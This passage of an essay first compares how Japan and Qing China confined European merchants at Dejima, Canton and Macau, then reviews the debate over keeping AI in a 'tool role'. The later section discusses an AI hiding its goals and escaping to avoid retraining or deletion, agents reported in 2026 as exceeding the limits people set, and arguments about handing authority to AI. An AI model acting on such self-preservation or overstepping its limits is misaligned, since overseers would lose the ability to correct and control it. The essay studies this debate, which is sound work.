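The senior councillors replied in July 1845 that Japan's "ancestral laws" allowed diplomatic relations only with Korea and Ryukyu, and trade only with China and the Dutch. They asked the king not to write again and said they would return any further letters unopened. Fujita Satoru, whose work Matsukata uses, finds that officials did not claim legal authority for these laws until the end of the eighteenth century. Totman, in the Association for Asian Studies essay, gives a domestic reason for keeping them, the old fear of what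 daimyo might gain from dealing with foreigners themselves.

Officials in Edo discussed bringing back the 1825 order, but Matsukata thinks the king's letter of warning still helped persuade them not to. The Dutch went on editing the news, and in 1851 the governor-general left American plans out of the special report to avoid causing the Japanese "unnecessary anxiety". But according to the University of Tokyo, the special reports did carry rumours of Perry's coming. The news also spread beyond the senior councillors. Katsu Kaishū, who later helped build Japan's navy, owned a handwritten copy of reports from 1847 to 1851, now in the National Diet Library's *Orandajin fusetsu gaki*.

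Ignorance therefore explains little about the shogunate's position after 1840. The shogunate knew what had happened to China and whom to fear next, but it did little more with this knowledge than avoid firing on foreign ships. The view that confinement hid the danger fits the eighteenth century better, when the shogunate depended on one supplier of news and asked it few serious questions.

### How Qing officials divided what they knew

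The linguists, compradors and hong merchants at Canton reported mostly on what foreigners did in the port. The beatings that Fordham describes had made the linguists less useful even for that.

A larger problem was how the empire divided its foreign relations. Mosca (2014), in *The Qing State and Its Awareness of Eurasian Interconnections, 1789–1806*, calls the policy "one country, one frontier". Officials directed each foreign people to a single place, such as Canton for Europeans and Kiakhta, on the Mongolian border, for Russians. One senior official there watched them, stopped their trade if necessary, and collected more detailed news about them than anyone in Beijing had. But he did not have to know what his colleagues on other frontiers had learned.

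The Qing could see past these divisions when they had a reason to. During a trade embargo on Russia, the Qianlong emperor came to believe that the Russians could not do without Chinese rhubarb, a medicine. Early in 1789 an official in Xinjiang, in the far west, seized nearly 8,000 pieces of rhubarb that merchants might have sold on to the Russians. On 16 February the emperor ordered controls across Xinjiang and Mongolia. Two days later he realised that European ships could carry rhubarb from Canton to countries that traded with Russia, so he banned its sale in Canton too. By late March the ban covered the rest of the coast, and the governor of Shandong had to watch 38 harbours. The emperor may have overrated rhubarb, but he plainly understood that Canton and Kiakhta belonged to one network of trade. He lifted the controls along with the embargo in 1792.

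That same year Britain appointed Lord Macartney as its first ambassador to China. Reports of his mission reached Beijing from three frontiers, each using a different name for Britain.

| Frontier | Source | Name for the British | What it said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canton | The English Company | Yingjili | The king was sending an embassy |
| Mongolia | A Russian officer, "Kapitan Wasili" | Anggiling | The envoy would ask for a site in Guangdong and for trade |
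| Tibet | Nepal, through officials in Lhasa | Pileng | A tribute mission was coming by sea |

The official in Mongolia could not tell who the Anggiling were. Beijing worked out that they were the English, and eventually that the Pileng, a people south of Tibet, were probably the English too. It could do this only because several reports reached the court at about the same time.

The Russian warning also casts doubt on the claim in a London Review of Books review that nobody in Beijing knew why Macartney had come. Seven months before it read his demands, the court had received a fairly accurate hint of what he wanted. Mosca could not find the original report, and presumes officials saw no need to do more once they had identified the country.

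### What the Macartney embassy revealed

Macartney met the emperor at his summer palace in September 1793. The embassy's interpreter was Li Zibiao, a Chinese Catholic priest whom Macartney had recruited in Europe. Harrison explains in *A faithful interpreter?* that Li was the only interpreter at the negotiations, which gave him considerable power. Li went back and forth between the two sides and helped each accept the other's position. Neither government could easily check what he told it.

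At the end of the month the emperor read a translation of the British demands, which included a permanent ambassador in Beijing, more ports, lower duties, one of the Zhoushan islands off Ningbo, and land near Canton. An ambassador would have let the British bypass the officials in Guangdong, as the Dutch later tried to bypass Nagasaki. The emperor refused everything. In his letter to George III he wrote that he had "no use for your country's manufactures". Historians and teachers have cited this line since the 1920s as proof that China failed to notice Britain's rise.

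Henrietta Harrison argues in *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III* that the line gives a false picture of what the emperor thought. Before the embassy left Beijing, the court warned the governors of the coastal provinces that England was "stronger and fiercer" than other Western countries and might make trouble now that it had not got its way. The court ordered them to prepare their defences and keep the English from occupying Zhoushan or the islands near Macau. It also ordered customs officials at Canton to charge the normal duties and stop their clerks from extorting money, so that the English would have no excuse to act.

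The emperor also wanted the embassy's warship, HMS *Lion*, to leave Zhoushan, where its sick sailors were resting. Its captain recorded that Chinese ships pursued him down the coast and that local people threw filth into their wells to keep his crews from getting water. As Macartney travelled south, officials put on military displays to impress him. The British noticed the large numbers of soldiers but criticized the artillery.

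Historians were slow to see this because of the documents they had. After the Qing fell in 1911, the scholars who published the first selections from its archives wanted to explain why it had failed. They chose papers about ceremony and left out those about defence, and Fairbank relied on their selection. In 1996 archivists in Beijing published more than 600 documents on the embassy. In these, the emperor pays far more attention to the British demands and the danger they posed than to whether Macartney would kowtow. This removes one of the main reasons for thinking the court was too complacent to notice Britain.

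The Qing still lacked a full picture of the danger. Mosca (2013), in *From Frontier Policy to Foreign Policy*, describes how Qing rulers and scholars slowly combined their scattered reports about foreign lands into one view of the world between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries, too late to help much. According to a review of his book, *Book Reviews--China* (2014), he concludes that the government did not recognise British India as a credible threat before the conflict became a war. This was a serious gap, because India supplied Britain with opium, troops and a nearby base. The practice of keeping each frontier's business separate helps explain it.

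The emperor sent his warning about the coast to the provinces himself, and governors reported what they had done about it. People in Guangdong still knew of it decades later, as a survey of the province's sea defences in 1838 and a history of its customs in 1839 both printed some of his instructions. Even so, a British force took Zhoushan in July 1840. There is evidence that Qing officials failed both to put information together and to act on it, but the failure to act probably mattered more in 1840. They could know that the English might seize the island without understanding British India, because an emperor had told their predecessors to defend it 47 years earlier.

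### What Europeans learned from inside the enclaves

Europeans studied their hosts despite being confined. Officials on Dejima had sworn not to discuss Japan with foreigners, but a young Japanese man secretly brought the physician Engelbert Kaempfer books and answered his questions during Kaempfer's two years there in the 1690s. Isaac Titsingh, who headed the post three times between 1779 and 1784, left more than 300 letters, some describing weddings, court life and the journey to Edo. Siebold took more than 500 Japanese books back to Europe despite his arrest, and smuggled out tea plants that helped start plantations in the Dutch East Indies.

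Europeans found it harder to learn Chinese at Canton, where the rules forbade it, but they progressed quickly after Macartney's visit. Mosca (2019), in *Comprehending the Qing Empire*, finds that between 1792 and 1820 the wars with France transformed European knowledge of the empire's four main languages, Chinese, Manchu, Mongolian and Tibetan.

Harrison's *The Perils of Interpreting*, which follows Li Zibiao and the younger Staunton, shows that some people in China had comparable knowledge of Europe. As tension between China and Britain grew, such knowledge became dangerous to have. Staunton could use his in Parliament, but a Chinese interpreter who helped the British too openly risked being treated as a traitor.

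## What comparison between the cases shows about why confinement held

The length of confinement is an uncertain test of how well it worked, because it depends on which events one counts as the start and end. For Japan, Martine van Ittersum (2015), reviewing Clulow's *The Company and the Shogun*, takes Perry's arrival in 1853 as the end. History Hit's *A Timeline of Feudal Japan’s ‘Nanban’ Trade with Europeans* uses the treaty of 1854, although the Dutch could not freely leave Dejima until the winter of 1855–56. Macau has no founding document, so one could start with the settlement of 1557 or with 1564, when, according to Fujitani, the governor-general brought the port firmly under his control. Fok follows the Macau policy up to the Opium War, but Chinese customs officers stayed in the town until 1849.

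| Enclave | Formal dates | Years in which officials enforced the main rules | When the host lost the power to expel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejima | 1641–1856, about 215 years | Residence rules for the same 215 years; trade ceilings from 1685, about 170 years | 1854–58 |
| Canton | 1757–1842, 85 years | Security merchants from about 1735, roughly 105 years, but only 85 before the opium ships moved offshore | 1840–42 |
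| Macau | 1557–1849, about 290 years | The governor-general's control from 1564, about 285 years; a settled procedure for killings from 1744, about 105 years | 1842–49 |

Going by formal dates, confinement lasted longest at Macau and shortest at Canton. If only the years of close supervision count, it lasted longest at Dejima, and Macau did no better than Canton, because Chinese officials left most of the town's affairs to its council until the 1740s. The last column is partly guesswork, since hosts rarely tested their power to expel foreigners. China had probably lost that power at Macau by 1842, but nobody could be sure until Governor Amaral defied Chinese authority in 1849.

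A more serious problem with judging the three regimes by how long they lasted is that they began up to two centuries apart but ended within about fifteen years of one another. How long each one lasted therefore depends mostly on when it started, and Macau's long duration is weak evidence that its methods were better than Canton's. Following the same merchants from one host to another is more useful.

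### The Dutch Company under strong and weak hosts

Pieter Nuijts, governor of the Dutch settlement on Taiwan, seized two Japanese ships there in 1628. His quarrel with Japanese merchants interrupted Dutch trade with Japan, and in 1632 the Company handed him over for punishment. Van Ittersum points out that handing him over contradicted the Company's claim to legal authority over its own employees.

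The Company had settled on Taiwan in 1624, after Chinese forces drove it from the Pescadores islands in the strait. Taiwan's people lived in separate villages, some of them at war with one another. According to van Veen (1996), in *How the Dutch Ran a Seventeenth-Century Colony*, the Company had listed 251 villages with 63,861 taxable inhabitants by 1648, and 351 villages by 1650. It also wanted farmers, and a review of Tonio Andrade's *How Taiwan became Chinese* (2008) explains that the Dutch advertised land in the Chinese province of Fujian and offered settlers protection in return for taxes. About 15,000 Chinese lived on the island by then. The Company thus claimed authority over more than 80,000 people on Taiwan, while in Nagasaki harbour it rented an area the size of two football pitches.

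A stronger force ended Dutch rule in Taiwan. Zheng Chenggong landed in 1661 with about 10,000 soldiers and besieged a fort that held 1,733 people (Cheng 2017, *The Dutch Deserter Hugo Rozijn and his Activities in East Asian Waters*). The siege lasted nine months.

Profit alone cannot explain this contrast. The Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, grew nutmeg, and the Company badly wanted to monopolise the trade. It wiped out the local population there and brought in slaves, while in Japan it was "utterly subservient", as Clulow and Mostert (2018) write in *The Dutch and English East India Companies*. A valuable trade gave the Company reason to obey a strong ruler or conquer a weak one. On Java the Company governed Batavia, while its chiefs on Dejima had to bargain for copper.

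In the same volume, Andrade discusses the economic historian Niels Steensgaard's argument that the Company used violence "rationally", in consistent pursuit of profit. If so, the same kind of calculation could have led the Company both to conquer Banda and to behave well at Nagasaki. The Dutch also deferred to stronger powers in Europe. Van Ittersum notes that in 1628 the city of Amsterdam supplied transport ships for the French siege of La Rochelle, the last Protestant stronghold in France. Ten years later the Company's Protestant gunners fired more than four hundred shots at the Christian rebels of Shimabara.

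*Like Devils Outside Their Land* reproduces a passage in which Jacques Specx, a senior Dutch Company official who hired Japanese soldiers to serve abroad, called them lambs in Japan, where severe justice restrained them, and "like devils outside their land". He was justifying harsh contracts, so his remark is poor evidence about Japanese soldiers, but it does show that he thought conduct depended heavily on who was in charge.

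"Strength" needs a closer definition, though, because Mughal India was hardly a weak state. Wilson, reviewing *The Company and the Shogun*, observes that the Dutch won larger concessions from Safavid Persia, Mughal India and Siam than from Japan, and that only Ming China contained them about as well. Wilson emphasises the reach of Tokugawa law. When a Company ship attacked a Chinese junk off Vietnam in 1657, Japanese courts ordered compensation. They could do this without naval force because the Company had to return to Nagasaki to trade.

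Wilson also sees Dutch submission as a deliberate choice by practical men, and *Myths of military revolution* explains European expansion before the Industrial Revolution mainly by such deference. But merchants will choose to defer only if they have something to gain from it. The English dealt with the same shogunate from the same port, Hirado, and gave up after a decade.

### Why Japan expelled the Portuguese and China kept them

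This comparison is less conclusive because the two hosts differed in several ways at once. The usual explanation is religion. According to Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), the shogunate had used 120,000 men against a rebel army of little more than 20,000 at Shimabara, and had chosen from the start to see the rising as a Christian revolt. Ming officials had faced no comparable revolt from Macau's converts.

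Liu Xiaomeng (2002), in *The Western Missionaries and Macao during the Period of Emperor Kangxi*, calls Macau the centre of Catholicism in the East under both the Ming and the Qing. A host government could evidently tolerate Catholic merchants, and even their priests, if it did not expect them to raise an army or win over a regional lord. Japan's shogunate, which governed through lords who had armies, did expect this.

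Clulow doubts that religion explains why the Dutch succeeded where the Portuguese failed. The Japan Times' 2016 review of his book, *The Company and the Shogun*, reports that he points instead to the Dutch submitting as the shogun's vassals. This explains well how the Dutch stayed, but it is less convincing about why the Portuguese had to go, since they had moved onto Dejima when ordered to and the shogunate still expelled them three years later.

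The hosts' alternative suppliers explain the timing better. Japan's rulers had objected to missionaries since 1587 but kept buying from the Portuguese for another half-century. By 1639 the Dutch had promised to make up the lost trade, and *Silk & Silver* reports that an average of 60 to 80 Chinese junks a year had been reaching Japan since 1613. When Macau sent an embassy in 1640 to ask the shogun to change his mind, the Japanese beheaded 61 of its 74 members. A government that still needed Macau's silk would probably have been more careful. But the rebellion had only just ended, so nobody can separate the effect of fear from that of having other suppliers.

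Ming officials had fewer alternatives when they let the Portuguese settle, because they had forbidden their own subjects to sail to Japan for silver. Pinto (2014), in *Manila, Macao and Chinese networks in South China Sea*, adds that they hoped to break the Portuguese partnership with Chinese smugglers further up the coast, though he thinks the settlement extended it instead.

China's need for Macau cannot fully explain its patience with the town, however. The junks that reached Japan show how widely traders evaded the Ming ban, and after 1639 Macau could no longer fetch Japanese silver. Yet Chinese officials let the town remain for another two centuries. They probably saw little reason to destroy a place they could force to obey by closing a gate.

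### One European buyer or many

The Dutch were the only Europeans at Nagasaki, and the city depended on foreign trade, so their threats to leave carried some weight. No single company at Canton had as much leverage. Yet the Dutch had their quotas cut while Canton's trade grew. The supply of exports probably mattered more than the number of buyers, because Japan was running short of metal to export and China could grow more tea.

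The number of companies mattered more for discipline. Japanese officials could hold one company responsible for any Dutch ship. Officials and merchants at Canton had to deal with several companies and with captains who belonged to none. Van Dyke writes that in 1704 the merchant Leanqua complained to English traders at Macau that a private English captain named Hamilton had plundered a junk. Canton's officials had no single European firm whose trade they could stop until somebody paid for the junk.

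Having several groups of foreigners also helped the hosts, because each group had privileges to protect. Pinto describes how a Chinese coastal official authorised the Spanish to settle at Pinhal, near Macau, in 1598. The Spanish had conquered Manila, and some of them had proposed to Philip II that Spain take China by force, a plan they dropped only after the Armada failed in 1588. To protect their own trade, the Portuguese of Macau opposed the newcomers so fiercely that the Spanish had to leave, which also removed a possible threat to China.

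### How each explanation fares

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how the record treats it.

| Explanation | Prediction | Where it succeeds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| State power | Merchants obey hosts who can hurt them and seize land from those who cannot | The Dutch in Japan and on Taiwan; the close timing of the three endings | Dutch gains over copper and prices; larger concessions in Mughal India |
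| Profit | Merchants keep the rules while trade pays and leave when it does not | Canton's growth; the English departure from Japan | The conquest of Banda; hong merchants who lost money but could not quit |
| Bargaining | Terms change when either side gains or loses an alternative | Copper deals at Nagasaki; the procedure of 1744 for killings at Macau | The executions of 1640; Macau's terms after it lost the Japan trade |

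Bargaining is the hardest of these explanations to refute, since almost any arrangement that lasts can be called a bargain afterwards. Macau provides a fair test. If the explanation is right, losing the Japan trade in 1639 should have weakened Macau's position and led Chinese officials to ask for more. Yet they did little to tighten their supervision until the 1730s and 1740s. The wars between the Ming and the Qing may account for some of the delay, but not for its continuing through decades of peace after 1684.

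The bargaining view is better at predicting how hosts made concessions. Luke Roberts, whose ideas Knoest applies to Nagasaki, found that open protesters in Tokugawa Japan often won their demands, but that the authorities then punished someone on the weaker side to restore the proper order. Events in China after James Flint's petition also fit this pattern well, as the authorities dismissed the Hoppo and executed the translator.

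State power and profit are harder to separate than the debate between historians suggests, because a threat of expulsion works only on a merchant who wants to stay, and a profitable trade restrains him only if he cannot seize it. The comparisons suggest that merchants kept to trade where the host controlled something they wanted and taking it by force was not worthwhile. The Banda Islanders had nutmeg but could not defend it, while Japan had metal and the strength to protect it. At Canton, the British government changed its mind between 1808 and 1839 about whether force was worthwhile. These conditions did not determine how much copper the Dutch would get or where a Portuguese killer would be hanged, which were open to bargaining.

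### What would settle the question

Three cases are very few, and these three were not independent. The same trade in silk and silver gave rise to Macau and drew the Dutch to Japan. Canton's residence rules relied on Macau, and one British victory undid the arrangements in both places. The choice of cases also favours arrangements that lasted. The English post at Hirado and the Spanish one at Pinhal deserve more attention because they show what happened when merchants found the terms too poor or a rival kept them out.

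The sources are also biased. Clulow and Mostert repeat the historian Sanjay Subrahmanyam's warning that the "congealed power" of the Company archive draws researchers in and blinds them to what Europeans did not record. Blussé, van Opstall and colleagues, in *The United East India Company (VOC) in Taiwan 1629-1662*, consider the daily registers of the Dutch fort the best source for that colony, but the Company itself kept those registers. Explanations of why confinement held also tend to emphasise state power when they rely on official edicts, and bargaining when they rely on the Dutch chiefs' diaries.

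Better records might settle some of the disagreement. For Nagasaki, the most useful would be letters between the magistrates and Edo from the 1740s and 1750s. If the senior councillors knew about the extra copper and allowed it, then the leeway was part of how the shogunate governed. If the magistrates hid it, they were bargaining without the shogunate's knowledge. Comparing the copper bought in Japan with the copper sold in India, year by year, would test the profit view, which would be hard to defend if the Dutch had stayed through a long run of real losses.

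At Canton, one could compare the Hoppos' revenue reports with the dates on which officials enforced or ignored the residence rules. Leniency in years when duties fell short would support profit as the explanation, while strictness after scares such as Flint's voyage would support security. For Macau, the best evidence would be a dated list of every closure of the Border Gate, with what Chinese officials demanded each time and what they accepted. If the town nearly always met the demands in full, it was subject to state power, even if both sides were polite about it. If officials often settled for less, especially in years when they needed the town's ships or taxes, the case for a bargain would be much stronger.

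## The dispute over keeping AI in a tool role

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now argue about whether to keep it in a "tool role", a limit similar to the one that restricted foreign merchants to trade. In this role, an AI system does tasks for people and holds no authority, property or aims of its own. Users could take this for granted when AI only answered questions, but they can't with AI agents, which take many steps by themselves towards a goal and may use software or spend money on someone's behalf.

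Some people want engineers and lawmakers to keep AI in a tool role. Others would let AI agents trade, but behind a boundary that protects the ordinary economy. Still others think competition will push AI out of that role, or that people would be safer if AIs had some rights.

### What Aguirre would allow and forbid

The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. He makes a detailed case for keeping AI as a tool in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*. Aguirre sorts AI systems by whether they are autonomous, general or highly capable. He thinks a system with only one of these properties causes few problems. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, is highly capable.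 He considers systems with two of the properties more useful but thinks they need much more careful management. He would ban building systems with all three, which include artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

This would still leave a large industry. Companies could build "oracles" that know a great deal but only answer questions, and specialised systems that outperform every human at one job. They could also link limited components into a larger system whose workings people can follow. Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions. Where a system acts alone, he wants its makers to state the probability that it will fail and justify that number, as engineers do in other fields where failures kill people. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. When he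 wrote, programmers could prove only simple properties of short programs, though he hoped AI would help them prove more.

Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can always build AGI later, once somebody knows how to do it safely, whereas they may not recover from building it too soon. He also expects AI tools to cause harm, including job losses, scams and manipulation, and is unsure whether society could manage it.

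That "maybe" was based on the assumption that tools would stay about as powerful as the leading systems of the time. Aguirre was writing in 2025, when he could still say that people were closely involved in what most AI systems did. His three properties also come in degrees. A company with a general and capable model could give it a little more autonomy every few months without any single step obviously breaking the rule, so a regulator would need both a ban and a way to measure autonomy.

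### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Aguirre's institute also helped to organise a political coalition, which met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026. The coalition's statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), was published on 4 March. Several of its 33 principles would put the tool role into law or engineering practice. The declaration states that people should have the authority and ability to understand and override AI systems, and that powerful systems need an off-switch. It also states that nobody should design a powerful system that can copy itself, improve itself without human help or resist shutdown. It calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

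The declaration also opposes legal personhood for AI, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The signatories also ask developers not to build AI that would deserve this status, so that the moral question never arises. A separate principle would stop companies from using an AI as a "liability shield", so a firm could not escape a lawsuit by blaming its software. In the United States, Utah had already barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 had proposed to stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

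The list of supporters is unusually broad. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, names the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The campaign's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), displays the logos of more than forty organisations.

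The breadth of support partly reflects how little the signatories had to commit to, since they agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles. Hardin reports a poll in which 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. This shows that the idea is popular, but the poll statement left out possible drawbacks, such as slower medical research or losing business to a foreign rival. The declaration also leaves people free to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". If most people delegated nearly everything, they could comply with that principle even though AI would no longer be just a tool.

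### Whether AI can be an agent at all

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, defends the tool role on different grounds. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) is a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said in a television interview that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan thinks this misuses the word, because an agent acts with forethought and intention and monitors and reflects on what it does, which machines cannot currently do.

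Margaryan therefore rejects two common descriptions of AI. Calling it a competitor credits machines with agency that belongs to whoever designs and controls them. Calling it a collaborator treats a person and a product as equals, though only the person can be morally responsible. Margaryan prefers to call AI an advanced tool that people use for their own purposes, and warns that they could still become too dependent on it.

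This is a useful reminder that a company stands behind every commercial AI system, but it is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's argument. He wants to ban certain systems because he thinks they would act for themselves and escape human control. Margaryan denies that current machines act in this sense. The practical problem is the same whoever is right about the word "act". An AI that empties a bank account does the same damage whether or not it had intentions, and somebody still has to decide whether to give it access. Margaryan's claim also covers only current machines, so it cannot settle what people should build next.

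### A separate economy for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect AI agents to buy and sell on a large scale, whether or not people want them to. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. In computing, a sandbox is a closed space where software can run without affecting anything else.

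They classify these economies by origin and by boundary. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it, and emergent if it arises as companies put more agents to work. Its boundary is permeable or impermeable, depending on how easily events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

| Origin | Permeable boundary | Impermeable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Agents simply take part in the human economy, which is where current trends lead | Some separation arises by accident, because people and AIs find it hard to do business with each other |
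| Intentional | Planned markets with controlled links to the outside, like most early proposals for AI sandboxes | A sealed market for safe experiments |

A completely sealed economy of AI agents would be useless because nobody outside could benefit from it, so Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as something for designers to adjust. They worry most about speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs apparently set off a sudden collapse in share prices before people could react. If agents traded everything that fast with no boundary around them, a similar failure could spread to wages, savings and supplies.

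Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two people who want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Each has an AI assistant that acts on its user's preferences, such as being near the beach. The assistants bid for the room, and one gives it up in return for payment in a currency that only agents use. It can then spend the money on something that matters more to its own user. To make this fair, everyone could start with the same amount. They take this idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a division of goods was fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share.

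They admit that equal money may not produce equal results. A better assistant could bid more cleverly, and people without an assistant would have nobody to bid for them. Early studies found that more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

Most of the proposed safeguards control who can enter the market and what can leave it:

- A separate currency would put some distance between the agents' trades and ordinary money, and people could supervise the exchange between the two.
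- Each agent would have a permanent digital identity. It would also carry credentials, signed electronically by a marketplace or other issuer, to prove what it had done before.
- Regulators could cancel the credentials of an agent that broke the rules. They could also make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.
- Other AI systems, called oversight agents, would watch for violations, because trades would happen too fast for people to check.
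- Some payments would require proof that a real and unique person stood behind the agent, perhaps through an iris scan or through other people vouching for them. Otherwise one user could collect many shares under false names.

Engineers already have versions of several of these tools, so the list is fairly practical. Tomašev and colleagues also concede that oversight agents would not be enough without a wider system of law. The harder problem is that no single company or government can decide how permeable the boundary is, because that depends on what everyone does. A firm whose agents deal directly with human customers would usually earn more than one that kept its agents inside. Tomašev and colleagues' account of how a boundary could work is much stronger than their account of who would agree to build it.

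It is also unclear how far the agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe would still be tools. An assistant that books a holiday works for somebody, but they expect even more agents to operate independently of any individual person. They also discuss proposals for AI systems that would run energy grids or fleets of robots and make their own transactions. A sandbox would limit where such agents could do business, much as the enclaves did for merchants, but it would not settle what the agents could own or whose interests they should serve.

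### Why competition rewards delegation

People can hand their decisions to AI even if nobody wants it in charge. Suppose two companies use equally good agents, but one makes a manager approve every step. The company without approvals will usually be faster and cheaper, at least until its agents make a costly mistake, so its competitor has a reason to drop them too. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same pressure among consumers. If assistants that negotiate faster get better deals, each user will want a faster one, and soon no person will be able to follow the bargaining.

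AI developers say they face this pressure too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow on their own, and wanted governments or other outsiders to restrain all of them together. They had some interest in saying this, since it shifted responsibility from their companies to governments. But their account fits the incentives, because a company that slows down alone may only lose customers to a less careful one.

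*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose most of their influence without an AI rebellion or any other dramatic event. Companies pay attention to people because they need workers and customers, and governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies. As AI takes over more of this work, these institutions have less reason to look after people. Voting and consumer choice still exist but carry less weight. The losses also reinforce one another. A firm that no longer needs workers can use its profits to influence the law, and a government that lives on taxes from such firms has less reason to listen to anyone else.

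In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think that arguments of this kind underestimate markets and democracy. They compare these arguments to Karl Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Marx saw real problems, such as pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth, but he did not foresee how societies would respond. Democracies built welfare states and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil. Jobs that nobody could have imagined, such as ultrasound technician, also replaced old ones such as coal mining.

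The comparison is weaker than it looks, because industrial employers still needed workers, while the argument for gradual disempowerment is that employers and governments may stop needing people. Goldstein and Salib rely partly on a standard defence of democracy, that it makes revolution less likely by letting rulers make believable promises to share wealth. But rulers with AI to do the work and keep order might have little fear of revolution. Still, Goldstein and Salib are right that a forecast should include the response to a problem as well as the problem. Voters who saw their influence shrinking could act while they still had some.

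They do not expect today's institutions to survive unchanged, either. They think AIs will eventually have to join the economic and political order in some form, and that this will require new rules, since an AI that could vote, for instance, could make a million copies of itself before an election.

### The case for limited AI rights

Salib and Goldstein proposed such rules in an earlier paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The rules would give some AIs a few private-law rights, mainly to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. The paper's argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether AIs can suffer.

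Suppose an AI has goals that its owner does not share. The owner can retrain or delete it at any time, so the AI has a reason to hide its goals and try to escape. The owner knows this and so has a reason to shut it down first. Each side may therefore attack even though both would do better by cooperating. If the AI could earn money and keep it, it could pursue its goals openly and would have something to lose by breaking the law. The usual example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips. If it is about as capable as a person, it would be safer buying metal with its wages than stealing it and risking being shut down.

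Supporters add that people would lose little from the policy if AI turned out to share human aims, because such an AI could give its earnings away. They also think people could grant these rights while keeping other controls.

The main objection to giving AIs rights is that it would make more of their behaviour legal without removing their reason to break the law. An AI that wanted paperclips and could own property would still get more of them if it could also cheat without getting caught. Supporters reply that people with very different aims mostly live together in peace, because laws usually make crime not worth the risk. Critics answer that most people also care about fitting in with others, and that nobody should assume an AI would.

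The case for giving AIs rights seems reasonable for AIs of roughly human ability whose crimes the police could detect. It is much weaker for far more capable AIs, because they might be able to take what they wanted, and any deal they offered could amount to extortion. Giving AIs such rights also conflicts directly with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, because an AI that owned property and went to court in its own name would already have a good part of legal personhood.

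### How much AI does in late 2026

While these arguments went on, the AI companies were delegating more of their own work to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that in September 2026 its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's codebase and was speeding up work on the next model. This figure is a poor measure of independence because it does not show how often a person chose the task, checked the result or stopped the agent halfway. On at least some occasions during 2026, agents also went beyond the limits people had set for them.

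Much of the industry seems to expect this trend to continue until AI makes most of the important decisions. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called this belief a "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry hold this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus. OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own.

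*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes no name but reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company. The employee did not want AI to rule over people, but saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed and feared that less than human extinction. The remark closely fits Ball's description, though one conversation is not enough to establish how common this view is.

### The argument of November 2026

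On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that some staff at Anthropic went further. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions who said some employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning starts with cases such as self-driving cars. Once statistics show that AI drives more safely than people, letting people drive leads to avoidable deaths. If AI then becomes better at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to let it decide may look unethical.

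Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources based on what they thought made sense to reward in humans. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

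Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Amodei called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought people might need to limit how independently AI built the next generation of AI, and to slow some uses so that workers could adapt.

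Amodei's rivals had been saying similar things, partly as criticism of Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a conference that month that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea", the phrase Amodei later used (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while building the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its report.

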